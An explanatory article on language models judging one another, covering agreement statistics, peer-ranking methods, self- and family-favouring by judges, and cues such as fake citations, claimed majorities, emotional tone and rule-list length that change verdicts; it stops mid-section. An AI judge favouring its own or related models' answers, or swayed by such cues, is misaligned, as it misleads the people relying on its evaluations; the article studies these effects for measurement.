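# Peer evaluation between language models as evidence of shared preferences

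## What does it mean for one language model to judge another, and what would count as a shared preference?

Peer evaluation is a research method in which language models score or compare one another's texts. A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The model that rates a text is called the judge, and the model that wrote it is called the author model. The judge's output is called the verdict, which can be a score, a choice between two texts, or a mark of right or wrong. Judges from different developers often give the same verdicts. Some readers take this as a sign that the models like the same things, or even hold the same values. Whether they are right depends on what a verdict measures and what else could make judges agree.

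*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the practice of using language models as judges to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which sought a cheap substitute for human raters. Six chat models answered 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs and picked the better one. When both named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time; coin flips would have given 50%. With ties counted, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, against 33% for random verdicts. The aim was to predict human preferences, which a model could do without having preferences of its own.

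Norman and colleagues describe judging by models as the dominant way to evaluate models. Verdicts are also used in training. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists learning from AI feedback among the uses of pairwise judging, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists reward modelling (scoring a model's outputs so that training can reinforce the better ones) and educational feedback among the uses of single scores. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), a judge picks the best of several candidate solutions to a problem.

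### From a prompt to a verdict

A judge is usually an ordinary chat model with a special prompt. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the text being evaluated, C is the context, and ⊕ combines them. The model's probability function, P, takes this combined input and produces the evaluation, E. The context contains the instructions, including the rubric, which lists the criteria the judge should apply.

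*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives typical instructions for a judge. To score a single response, the judge is told to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and to return only a whole number from 0 to 100. For a pairwise choice, the judge sees two responses to the same question and answers A, B or TIE. In other designs, the judge answers a yes/no question or is given a correct solution for comparison. Gu and colleagues note that some designs split the tie option into "both good" and "both bad".

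In pairwise judging, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of texts, so ten answers already make 45 pairs. Single scores require fewer judgments but tend to bunch together. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites earlier work in which most ratings of papers were 6 or 7. In its own test, pairwise judging did better because of where the single scores fell on the scale, not because of how they ordered the papers. A harsh judge and a mild one can therefore disagree on every score and still produce the same ranking. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compares a harsh judge of this kind to a very strict teacher.

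In pairwise comparisons, many judges change their choice when the two answers swap places, so researchers usually ask twice, once in each order. They differ in how they treat contradictory results. Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie, while *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* assigns the win at random. The rule affects any later count of agreement, because two judges that both contradict themselves on a pair will always agree under the tie rule but only half the time under the random one.

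### Reading a preference from probabilities

The written verdict is the last step of a calculation. At each point in its reply, a model computes a raw score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *SCOPE* (2026) takes the raw scores of just two tokens, "A" and "B", at the start of the reply, and applies softmax to those alone:

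P(A) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

With raw scores of 2 and 1, P(A) is 0.73. The written verdict would just be "A", as it would be at 0.51 or 0.99. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calculates the probability of a "yes" verdict in the same way, dividing the total probability of all tokens that express "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no".

The same idea works for scores. Suppose that for one text a judge puts probability 0.6 on a score of 7 and 0.4 on an 8, and for another text 0.6 on a 7 and 0.4 on a 4. The most likely score is 7 for both texts, so they tie, but the probability-weighted means are 7.4 and 5.8. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared both methods against human labels and found the mean more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. They also found that asking the judge to reason in writing first made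 its probabilities more lopsided, which removed some of the information about slight preferences.

Reading token probabilities can also suggest a preference that the judge does not have. Some judges do not begin their reply with a verdict, so comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that point measures something else. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found this on 12% to 49% of pairs for three Qwen3 judges, but on under 3% for two other models. On the 924 pairs where a judge had not yet given a verdict, the choice read from the probabilities flipped 89.7% of the time when the answers swapped places, compared with 47.5% when the judge was allowed to finish its reply. Most of the providers that Norman and colleagues studied do not release token probabilities, so for many commercial models researchers can only count written verdicts.

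### Preferences and values

A preference here means a stable tendency to choose one kind of thing over another, even when the order, the wording of the prompt, and the particular texts change. A single verdict is not enough to show one. Judges do not always meet this standard. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reviews work on judges that choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, so that no ranking of the three texts fits their choices.

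Stable verdicts aren't enough to show that a judge prefers a certain quality, because a judge that ignored the texts completely could be perfectly stable. The verdicts also have to respond to changes in that quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measured seven judges in four domains and gave them 0.945 for reliability but only 0.319 for how far their verdicts responded to real changes in the quality they were supposed to judge.

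A value is a preference that guides the model's own conduct across situations as well as its verdicts under instructions. If a judge marks down flattery because the rubric forbids it, showing that the model values candour would also require evidence that it avoids flattery in its own conversations, when no rubric mentions the subject. Asking the model is a poor substitute for this evidence, because *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a mismatch between models' descriptions of themselves and their behaviour. Both definitions concern only behaviour and leave open whether a model feels anything.

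In an early inference of this sort, Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had "a relatively stable internal rubric" because its pairwise choices matched those implied by its own single scores 97% of the time. But that figure excludes ties and order-dependent verdicts, and the match was 70% with them included. Even the higher figure would show only that one model applied similar criteria in two formats, with instructions supplied in both prompts. It could support a claim about a preference, but it isn't evidence about values.

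### Four claims

The remark that models "like each other's work" can mean four different things. From weakest to strongest, these are that a judge is accurate, that judges agree, that a judge favours models resembling it, and that the models share values. Each can be true without the next, as it can among teachers marking schoolwork.

A judge's accuracy is how often it matches a reference label, an independent record of which answer is right or better. Two judges can be equally accurate and still often disagree. If two teachers mark the same 100 spelling answers and each marks 80 correctly, but they make their mistakes on different answers, they agree on only 60.

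Agreement means that judges give the same verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are correct. Two teachers with the same answer key will agree on nearly every exam paper, even if neither favours pupils who resemble them.

Affinity bias is a judge's tendency to give texts by similar models more credit than their quality warrants. It most closely resembles self-preference, in which a judge favours its own text. A teacher, for example, may overrate essays written in the style she learned at school, yet disagree with the pupils who write that way about whether copying homework is acceptable.

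Showing that models share values would require evidence of how they behave when they are not judging. These claims are listed in order of ambition, but evidence for a stronger claim does not automatically establish the weaker ones. For example, a judge could favour related models and still be very inaccurate.

Even a judge's accuracy is hard to establish when the reference labels come from people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that pooling the labels of human raters who disagree often makes judges seem to match or surpass humans. On one rubric in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), the average correlation between a judge and a single human rater was 0.418, below the 0.474 between two humans. Compared with the mean of three raters, the same judges scored 0.519 and appeared to beat the humans, because the average of several people is a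 less noisy target than one person.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement also misleads because some of it would occur by chance. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio describe two raters who each put 95% of items in the first of two categories. If they worked independently, they would still agree on 90.5% of items (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

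Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters actually reached:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the chance level, and negative below that. Suppose two judges compare 200 pairs of answers. Each picks the first answer 70% of the time, and they agree on 79% of the pairs:

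| | Judge 2 picks first | Judge 2 picks second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 picks first | 119 | 21 | 140 |
| Judge 1 picks second | 21 | 39 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Two independent judges who each pick the first answer 70% of the time would both pick the first on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and both pick the second on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5, which means the observed agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

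Correcting for chance can make agreement look much weaker. In a study by Thakur and colleagues, Llama-3 8B's raw agreement with humans was well above 80%, but its chance-adjusted score was 59 out of 100. They used Scott's pi, which assumes one common set of rates for both raters, because of theoretical objections to kappa; when the two raters have identical rates, as in the table, pi and kappa are equal. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that GPT-4o matched the labels on 66.7% of items in JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers, for a kappa of only 0.309. Their most striking result, an average gap of 38.6 points between raw agreement and kappa on Zheng's question set, needs more caution. They put chance agreement there at about one third, so raw agreement of 85% should give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Much of the gap probably comes from leaving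 ties out of the raw figure.

Kappa corrects only for the agreement expected from how often each judge gives each verdict overall. It still includes agreement caused by anything that pushes both judges the same way on the same items, whether that is good sense or a shared mistake.

### What else could make judges agree

At least five factors other than a shared preference could explain a kappa of 0.5 between two judges, and several may operate at once.

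- Real quality. One answer is better and both judges can tell. Mukherjee and colleagues found judges much closer to humans on the one rubric with a checkable answer: they reached 88% of the human level of agreement there, against 58% and 66% on two subjective rubrics. Reference labels help to separate this explanation from the rest.
- Common instructions. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, two judges with one rubric agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 evaluations, a kappa of 0.942. Three people with the same rubric also agreed closely, with kappas from 0.852 to 0.894. A good rubric is meant to produce this, so researchers would have to vary or remove it to find out what the judges bring themselves.
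- Common surface habits. Two judges that both lean towards the longer answer, or the one they see first, will agree without any common view of the content. Swapping the order and equalising the length are the obvious checks.
- Common errors. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with clinicians on 50 items, and all four were more lenient than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5's disagreements ran 16 to 1 towards leniency; Grok's, the most balanced, ran 10 to 4. A larger panel of such judges would repeat the tilt. Researchers can use a measure called CAPA to gauge how far two models' mistakes coincide beyond chance.
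- Training on one another's output. Wang and colleagues cite studies that train a student model directly on a judge's probabilities, which copies the verdicts themselves. Less direct routes exist too: Mukherjee and colleagues point to overlapping training texts and similar training objectives. Comparing models with and without a common ancestry would help, but developers seldom disclose enough to establish it.

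Common errors are the hardest of these to tell from a shared preference. In a comparison of health advice in Indian languages, Mukherjee and colleagues found a kappa of 0.445 between judges and only 0.128 between judges and humans. This pattern could arise if the judges share a preference that differs from the human one, or if they make the same errors. Agreement figures alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and where no answer key exists, it is unclear what the difference between them would be.

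## What happens when a group of models rate one another's answers?

When every model in a group answers the same questions and then judges the others' answers, the verdicts form a table with one row per judge and one column per author model. Researchers usually want a ranking from this table, without paying human raters or writing an answer key, so they combine each column into a single number. To do this, they have to decide how much weight to give each judge and whether to let models judge their own answers. The table also shows which judges favour which authors. This pattern is the part relevant to shared preferences, but it is lost when the table is reduced to a ranking.

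### Weighting judges by their own win rates

In *PRD*, Li, Patel and Du (2023) had five chat models answer 80 open-ended questions, ranging from emails to mathematics. The same five models then compared every pair of answers in both orders. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons its answers won, with a tie counting as half a win.

Peer Rank, a ranking method, starts by counting all judges equally. It then weights each judge based on its own win rate as an author, recomputes the win rates with the new weights, and repeats until the win rates stabilize. To turn win rates into weights, it rescales the win rates so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then divides each by the total, so the worst model's judgments don't count.

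| Model | Win rate, equal weights | Final weight as judge | Win rate, final weights | Win rate, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.749 | 48.8% | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Claude | 0.662 | 37.7% | 0.685 | 0.689 |
| Vicuna | 0.393 | 8.2% | 0.376 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.375 | 5.3% | 0.346 | 0.314 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.320 | 0% | 0.290 | 0.286 |

(The three smallest weights follow from applying the rule to the final win rates.)

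The weighted panel ranked the five models in the same order as people did, but so did the panel with equal weights. Weighting brought most of the win rates closer to the human figures. On individual comparisons, the weighted panel matched the human majority 67.3% of the time, against 64.3% for GPT-4 alone. A panel can therefore reproduce the human ranking while disagreeing with people on about a third of individual comparisons.

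Li and colleagues kept each model's votes for its own answers, and report that removing them made the results worse. GPT-4 was the most accurate judge they reported, so removing its self-votes may have hurt because it left only weaker judges to rate its answers. Giving more weight to votes from highly rated models resembles PageRank, in which a link from an important web page counts for more. EigenTrust applies the same idea to trust between computers, and EigenBench applies it to verdicts about values.

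The other half of the method is a discussion, in which two judges read each other's reviews and may change their choices. On 140 long-form questions, GPT-4 initially matched the human choice 72.9% of the time and Claude 67.1%. After discussions that GPT-4 opened, the rate of agreement with the human choice was 74.3%. Speaking order affected which judge changed its choice. When the two initially disagreed, GPT-4 never changed its choice if it spoke first. Agreement reached this way is partly a product of the conversation, so it shouldn't count as two judges independently preferring the same answer.

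### Learning the weights

Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PICO*, made the idea behind Peer Rank's weights into an explicit assumption: models that answer better also judge better. Their method, PiCO, took 15 models, mostly small open ones plus GPT-3.5, and questions from three public collections that come with human rankings. For each question it pairs up anonymous answers and draws other models at random to judge them. (Their separate analysis of bias does use models' verdicts on their own answers.) An author's score is the total weight of the verdicts in its favour:

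G(author) = sum of w(judge) over all comparisons that the author won

PiCO sets the weights w without human input. It searches for the weights that correlate most strongly with the scores, so that the models whose ratings count most are the ones that score highest. It also removes the lowest-scoring models from the judges, one at a time, until 9 of the 15 are gone.

Ning and colleagues tested the assumption by setting the judges' weights manually. They first assigned weights from 1 down to 0 in the order of the human ranking, then equal weights, then weights in the reverse order. The figures are Spearman correlations with the human ranking, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

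| Judge weights | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse of human ranking | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Equal | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Human ranking | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Learned by PiCO | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The PiCO paper presents this as support for the assumption, and the results go in the expected direction in every column. But weighting judges by their human ranking added only 0.01 or 0.02 over equal weights. The much larger gain from the learned weights must have another source, probably ignoring the weak judges entirely, since the hand-set weights still gave a model in the middle of the ranking half a vote. A single stronger judge from outside the pool, Claude 3, did about as well as PiCO on Chatbot Arena (0.90) and somewhat worse on the other two collections (0.85 and 0.79).

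### Models that also write the questions

People chose the questions in PiCO and Peer Rank. In *PeerRank*, a method they later renamed Agents-as-Peers, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had the models write the questions too. Twelve commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 35 questions in five categories, 420 in total. All twelve answered every question, with web search results for current events only. They then scored all the answers from 1 to 10, with names hidden and the order shuffled. A model's peer score is the unweighted mean of the scores its answers received from the other eleven.

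Models scored only about 0.04 points higher on average when answering questions they had written themselves. A human annotator found only 346 distinct tasks among the 420 questions, and six models had separately written the same puzzle about machines that make widgets. This overlap could equally reflect a shared taste in puzzles or famous examples common to the models' training texts.

Margalit and colleagues compared the peer scores with accuracy on two tests that have answer keys. Across the 12 models, the correlation was 0.904 on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, and 0.873 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models' ratings of themselves had a much lower correlation with accuracy on TruthfulQA, at 0.538. Twelve models is a small sample (the usual 95% interval around 0.904 runs from roughly 0.69 to 0.97), but this is still good evidence that peer scores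 can identify which models in a group answer correctly. Peer scores matched human opinion less closely, with a correlation of 0.520 with one human annotator, though one person is a noisy standard.

The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. When Margalit and colleagues turned the same scores into wins and losses and computed Elo ratings, as in chess, several models changed places, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.755.

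### Separating quality, leniency and favouritism

Margalit and colleagues measure self-favouring as the score a model gives itself minus the mean score its peers give it. They acknowledge that this gap also reflects how strict the model is as a judge. A made-up table with three models shows how misleading it can be:

| | Author A | Author B | Author C | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
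| Judge B | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Judge C | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Author's mean | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6.67 |

Judge C ranks itself last, with a score of 5. Both of its peers also give it a 5, so the gap between its own rating and theirs is zero, and C looks impartial. A and B each have a gap of 1.5.

To see what is going on, split each score into four parts:

score = overall mean + author quality + judge leniency + remainder

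Author quality is the author's column mean minus the overall mean, and judge leniency is the judge's row mean minus the overall mean. For A's score of itself, the overall mean is 6.67, A's quality as an author is +1.33 and its leniency as a judge is +0.33. These add up to 8.33. The actual score was 9, which leaves a remainder of +0.67. For C's score of itself, the sum is 6.67 − 1.67 − 0.67 = 4.33, and the actual score was 5, so the remainder is again +0.67. The full set of remainders is:

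| | Author A | Author B | Author C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Judge B | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Judge C | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.67 |

All three models favour themselves by the same amount. This is harder to see in C's ratings because C marks the other models about a point lower than their peers do, but gives itself the same 5 that A and B give it. With one point subtracted from each self-rating, A and B both give 8, 7 and 5, and C gives each model one point less (7, 6 and 4). The remainder is 0.67 rather than 1 because the averages already include a third of the extra point.

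If judges had an affinity bias, favouring authors from their own model family, the cells for those pairs would also have positive remainders. In real data the remainder also includes chance and the quirks of particular judges, so one high cell means little, and researchers would have to look for a pattern over many questions. They also need to collect the self-ratings, even if they leave them out of the ranking. *PeerRank* does this, and so does *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), where every model ranks all the anonymous answers, including its own.

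Leniency, by contrast, has little effect on a ranking when every judge scores every author. With 12 models and no self-ratings, a judge that is one point stricter than the rest lowers every author's mean by 1/11 of a point except its own. This explains why Margalit and colleagues found almost the same ranking after adjusting for severity. They also found that higher-ranked models tended to be stricter (a correlation of −0.685). A small part of this correlation comes from excluding self-ratings. The best author never scores its own answers, which are the best, so the average score it gives is lower even if its standards are the same as everyone's. With 12 models, though, the resulting gap between two judges' averages is only an eleventh of the difference in quality between their own answers.

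The split cannot distinguish a preference that all the judges share from author quality, which is a serious limitation for anyone looking for shared preferences. If every judge adds a point for answers with bullet points, authors that use them get higher column means, and the calculation counts the extra point as author quality. The remainder can reveal only preferences that differ between judges.

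Averaging a group's ratings can hide part of a family's favouritism. Consider four equally good models, three of them from one family, that rate one another and themselves. If every judge adds a point for each model in its own family, including itself, the three related models gain an average of 0.75 points each and the fourth gains 0.25. Leaving out self-ratings widens the gap, because the related models still gain 0.67 points each and the fourth gains none. Excluding self-ratings is the usual safeguard against self-favouring, but it does not correct for family favouritism when most of the models come from one family.

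### Do better authors make better judges?

Peer Rank and PiCO both rely on the assumption that models that give better answers are also better judges. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models twice, once by how often OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred their answers to a baseline, and once by how well their verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.971 on a set of hard technical questions and 0.839 on a more open-ended set. These figures exclude more than half of the comparisons, because GPT-4o's verdicts on them were inconsistent when the order of the answers was swapped. With those comparisons included, the correlations were 0.793 and 0.743.

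However, both rankings were based on GPT-4o's verdicts. A model that resembled GPT-4o would write answers that GPT-4o rated highly and give verdicts that matched GPT-4o's, without being especially good at either task. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this. The version of their test based on GPT-4o's verdicts ranked an earlier GPT-4o second, and the version based on Claude's verdicts ranked a Claude model first.

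*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with answer keys to compare how accurately models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families answered questions with how accurately they judged answers. The correlations were 0.795 for competition mathematics, 0.708 for general knowledge and 0.899 for programming. So where answers are right or wrong, models that are better at a task are generally better at judging answers to it, at least across models that differ a lot in ability.

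The assumption that better authors are better judges can fail for particular models, and it did in Peer Rank's own data. Claude was the second-best author, so its votes carried 37.7% of the total weight. As a judge, it matched human choices 60.7% of the time, slightly less than GPT-3.5, which matched them 62.1% of the time but had a weight of about 5%. On the long-form questions, Claude was well ahead of GPT-3.5 as a judge. A model's rank as an author is at best a rough guide to its skill as a judge, and how well the two match can vary from one set of questions to the next.

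A more direct approach is to estimate each judge's skill from its verdicts. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, model the chance that judge k prefers author i to author j as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where s is an author's quality and γ is how sharply the judge responds to differences in quality. In one pool of eight judges, the highest γ was 3.511 and the lowest 0.046. If two authors are one unit apart, the first judge picks the better one 97% of the time and the second 51%, which is hardly better than a coin. Estimating γ raised the Spearman correlation with a human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996 on Chatbot Arena data, and moved GPT-4 from third place to first. The gain should be largest in mixed pools. With six weak judges and two strong ones, the correlation with a reference ranking rose from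 0.83 to 0.92, although that reference came from the same weighting method applied to the full data, which gives it an advantage.

Xu and colleagues point out that γ measures how decisively a judge follows the ranking the method learned from all the judges together, not whether the judge is correct. They assume that judges err independently, and leave shared biases to future work.

### When most of the judges share an error

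Suppose five models answer questions on which three of them share a misconception. Those three give the wrong answer and prefer it when judging, while the other two answer and judge correctly. All five judge identical answers to be tied. With equal weights, each mistaken model has a win rate of 0.55 and each correct one 0.425. Peer Rank then rescales these figures to 1 and 0, so the two correct models lose their votes. In the next round the win rates become 0.75 and 0.125 and stay there. If the three had been right, the same steps would have removed two bad judges. The method amplifies what the majority believes, and the table doesn't show whether the majority is right.

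How often this matters depends on how much judges' errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and that the panel did little or no better than its best member. A standard formula shows how the loss comes about. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

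Nine judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Reweighting the votes doesn't help, because they don't contain the missing information. Recruiting judges from different developers isn't enough either, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not by itself make errors independent when all the judges worked from the same prompt. Unanimity in such a panel is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, both that an answer is good and that the models separately came to like it.

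The same weighting now appears in training. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), two models compete to answer a question and the rest score them, with more weight for judges that have a better record in earlier duels. The competitors can't vote in their own duel, but the judges' reputations still depend on their peers' scores, so a misconception shared by most of the group could give the models that hold it more influence. A method called PRE avoids this circularity by weighting judges by their results on an exam with human labels, which other models' votes can't change. In Ning and colleagues' comparison, PRE came slightly behind PiCO, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.86.

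## What besides the quality of an answer changes a judge's verdict?

Peer scores can't distinguish good answers from answers with some other feature that every judge likes. To find out what else judges respond to, researchers change one feature of an answer, hold the rest fixed, and count how many verdicts change. If an answer wins more often after they add an invented citation, the judge must be responding to the citation.

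### Changing one thing at a time

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, collected twelve such tests in a catalogue called CALM. In most of them, a judge compares two answers, one better than the other. For some tests, an AI model pads one answer with redundant sentences, rewrites it in an emotional tone, or invents a book, web page or quotation to support it. Other tests leave the wording of the answers alone and, for example, swap their order or add a sentence to the prompt claiming that 90% of people think one of them is better.

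The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. It needs a baseline, because judges sometimes change their verdict when they receive exactly the same prompt twice. The share of verdicts that survive a plain repeat is the consistency rate. In 2024, ChatGPT kept 56.6% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places and 90.6% when nothing changed. The difference, 34 verdicts in every 100, is the effect of order. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, call this difference the excess:

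excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

The excess over chance underestimates the real effect. Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance and a fake citation changes 20. Chance will change about 2 of those 20 back and change about 8 of the other 80, so about 26 verdicts will differ from the original. Subtracting the 10 chance changes leaves an excess of about 16, not 20.

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues repeated nine of the CALM tests on seven chat-model judges and fixed two problems. CALM's published data always put the better answer first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked accurate. They shuffled the order to prevent this. CALM also padded only the worse answer, so a judge that penalised padding would have kept choosing the better answer and appeared unaffected. They padded the better answer as well, and did the same with fake citations.

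### What sways judges in 2026

The table gives the excess as the number of verdicts changed per 100. The last column covers GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
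| Fake citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Strong model's name on the worse answer, weak model's name on the better | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

Bias from the order of the answers used to be the best-known kind, and it has almost disappeared from the newer judges. Every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore order, length and names, but the two older judges didn't follow it nearly as well.

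Padding an answer by repeating what it already says used to improve its verdicts but now worsens them. When the better answer was padded, its share of the verdicts rose by 9 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and fell by 10 to 19 points with the 2026 judges. The common remark that models prefer long answers is therefore out of date, at least when the extra length adds no content. Judges may still favour longer answers that contain more.

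Fake citations now also make judges less likely to pick an answer. The typical 2026 judge picked the better answer 67% of the time when neither answer had citations. This rose to 89% when the worse answer had a fake citation and fell to 31% when the better answer had one. I hesitate to call all of this bias, because some of the citations were absurd.

One answer, about a young bird leaving its nest, came with an invented Nelson Mandela quotation about independence and growth. A judge may be right to mark an answer down for that. Lukassen and colleagues accept this, and note that only a test with real citations could settle the question.

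Tone also changes verdicts, and here too the change may not be a mistake. An emotional rewrite of the better answer cut the typical 2026 judge's accuracy from 97% to 30%. In one example, a sum about the price of two cars, the angry rewrite opens with a question about whether the answer has to be spelled out. Both answers are correct, and many people would also choose the polite one, even if it was less clear.

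CALM doesn't test whether formatting changes a verdict, which it could do by adding headings and bullet points to an answer without changing its words. Lukassen and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which rich formatting swayed both model and human judges. The format of the verdict matters too. Möller and Ostermann (2026) report that the same model gives systematically different scores when it has to answer True or False instead of rating from 1 to 5. Two judges could therefore disagree only because they use different verdict formats.

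### Agreement from a shared habit

Judges from different developers tend to change their verdicts on the same texts. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, most of them chat models retrained to return a probability for each option instead of writing a reply. The prompts that most easily flipped these models' verdicts also tended to be the ones that most easily flipped the 2026 chat models' verdicts (correlation 0.95). For rewrites that changed emotional tone, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in the chat models' flips, so some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none. Either the judges share a reaction to tone, or some of the rewrites made the answers worse in other ways. Human verdicts on the same items would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody has collected them.

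A shared habit of this kind can produce a respectable kappa. Suppose two judges compare pairs of equally good answers, and each independently picks the tidier answer 80% of the time. They both pick the tidier answer on 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and both pick the other on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68%. If the tidier answer comes first half the time, each judge picks the first answer half the time and chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.36. More generally, if each judge picks the tidier answer with probability q,

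κ = (2q − 1)²

Researchers can detect a habit of favoring tidier answers by recording each verdict as "tidier" or "less tidy" instead of "first" or "second". With these labels, the agreement expected by chance rises to 68% and kappa falls to zero. A stable liking for tidy answers would still count as a superficial shared preference, but not as a shared value.

Judges that share a base model can react quite differently to the same cue. A claimed majority changed 6 of 100 verdicts by Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 of 100 by two typed decision models built on it. The retraining, the different form of the request or the lack of a written explanation could each explain the difference.

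### The same rule in a longer list

Researchers can also hold the answer fixed and change the instructions. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues did this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026). They asked judges whether a chatbot's response broke a particular rule, and showed the rule either alone or within a longer set of up to 57 rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

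A judge's verdict can depend on how many rules it is shown. In one case, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. When shown only the rule against giving regulated advice, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke it, but it found no violation when shown all 57 rules. In another case, the chatbot told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. When shown only the relevant rule, GPT-OSS-120B judged that this encouraged illegal behaviour, but when shown all 57 it judged that this encouraged safe behaviour.

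Liao and colleagues found that the judges were almost always more lenient when given the longer list of rules, and every model they tested became more inconsistent as the number of rules grew. Further training and clearer rules reduced the inconsistency, but there was no reliable improvement from prompting the judges to reason in a structured way.

Some of this leniency is arguably justified. Lawyers read a clause in light of the whole contract, and a rule about preventing harm could reasonably soften a rule about illegal behaviour. That defence suits the drunk driver case better than the melatonin case, where Claude Haiku 5.5 noted that a safety disclaimer was missing and then excused the omission.

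In peer evaluation, how much judges agree depends partly on the rules they are given. A long rubric can make judges look more alike. If they all become lenient, they will all answer "no violation" most of the time, and that alone will raise their raw agreement. Loosely worded rules can make them agree less. *SciIntBench* found near-perfect agreement between two judges with one detailed rubric, but *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* reports that five models disagreed in over half of the scenarios on 20 of 56 rules drawn from an adapted version of the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude.

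### Identical code under different names

Most peer evaluations hide who wrote each answer. A small experiment in September 2026 instead varied the stated author while keeping the work the same. The judges were Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, three open-weight models (which anyone can download). They reviewed short pieces of Python code, and a tag in the prompt named the AI model that had supposedly submitted the code.

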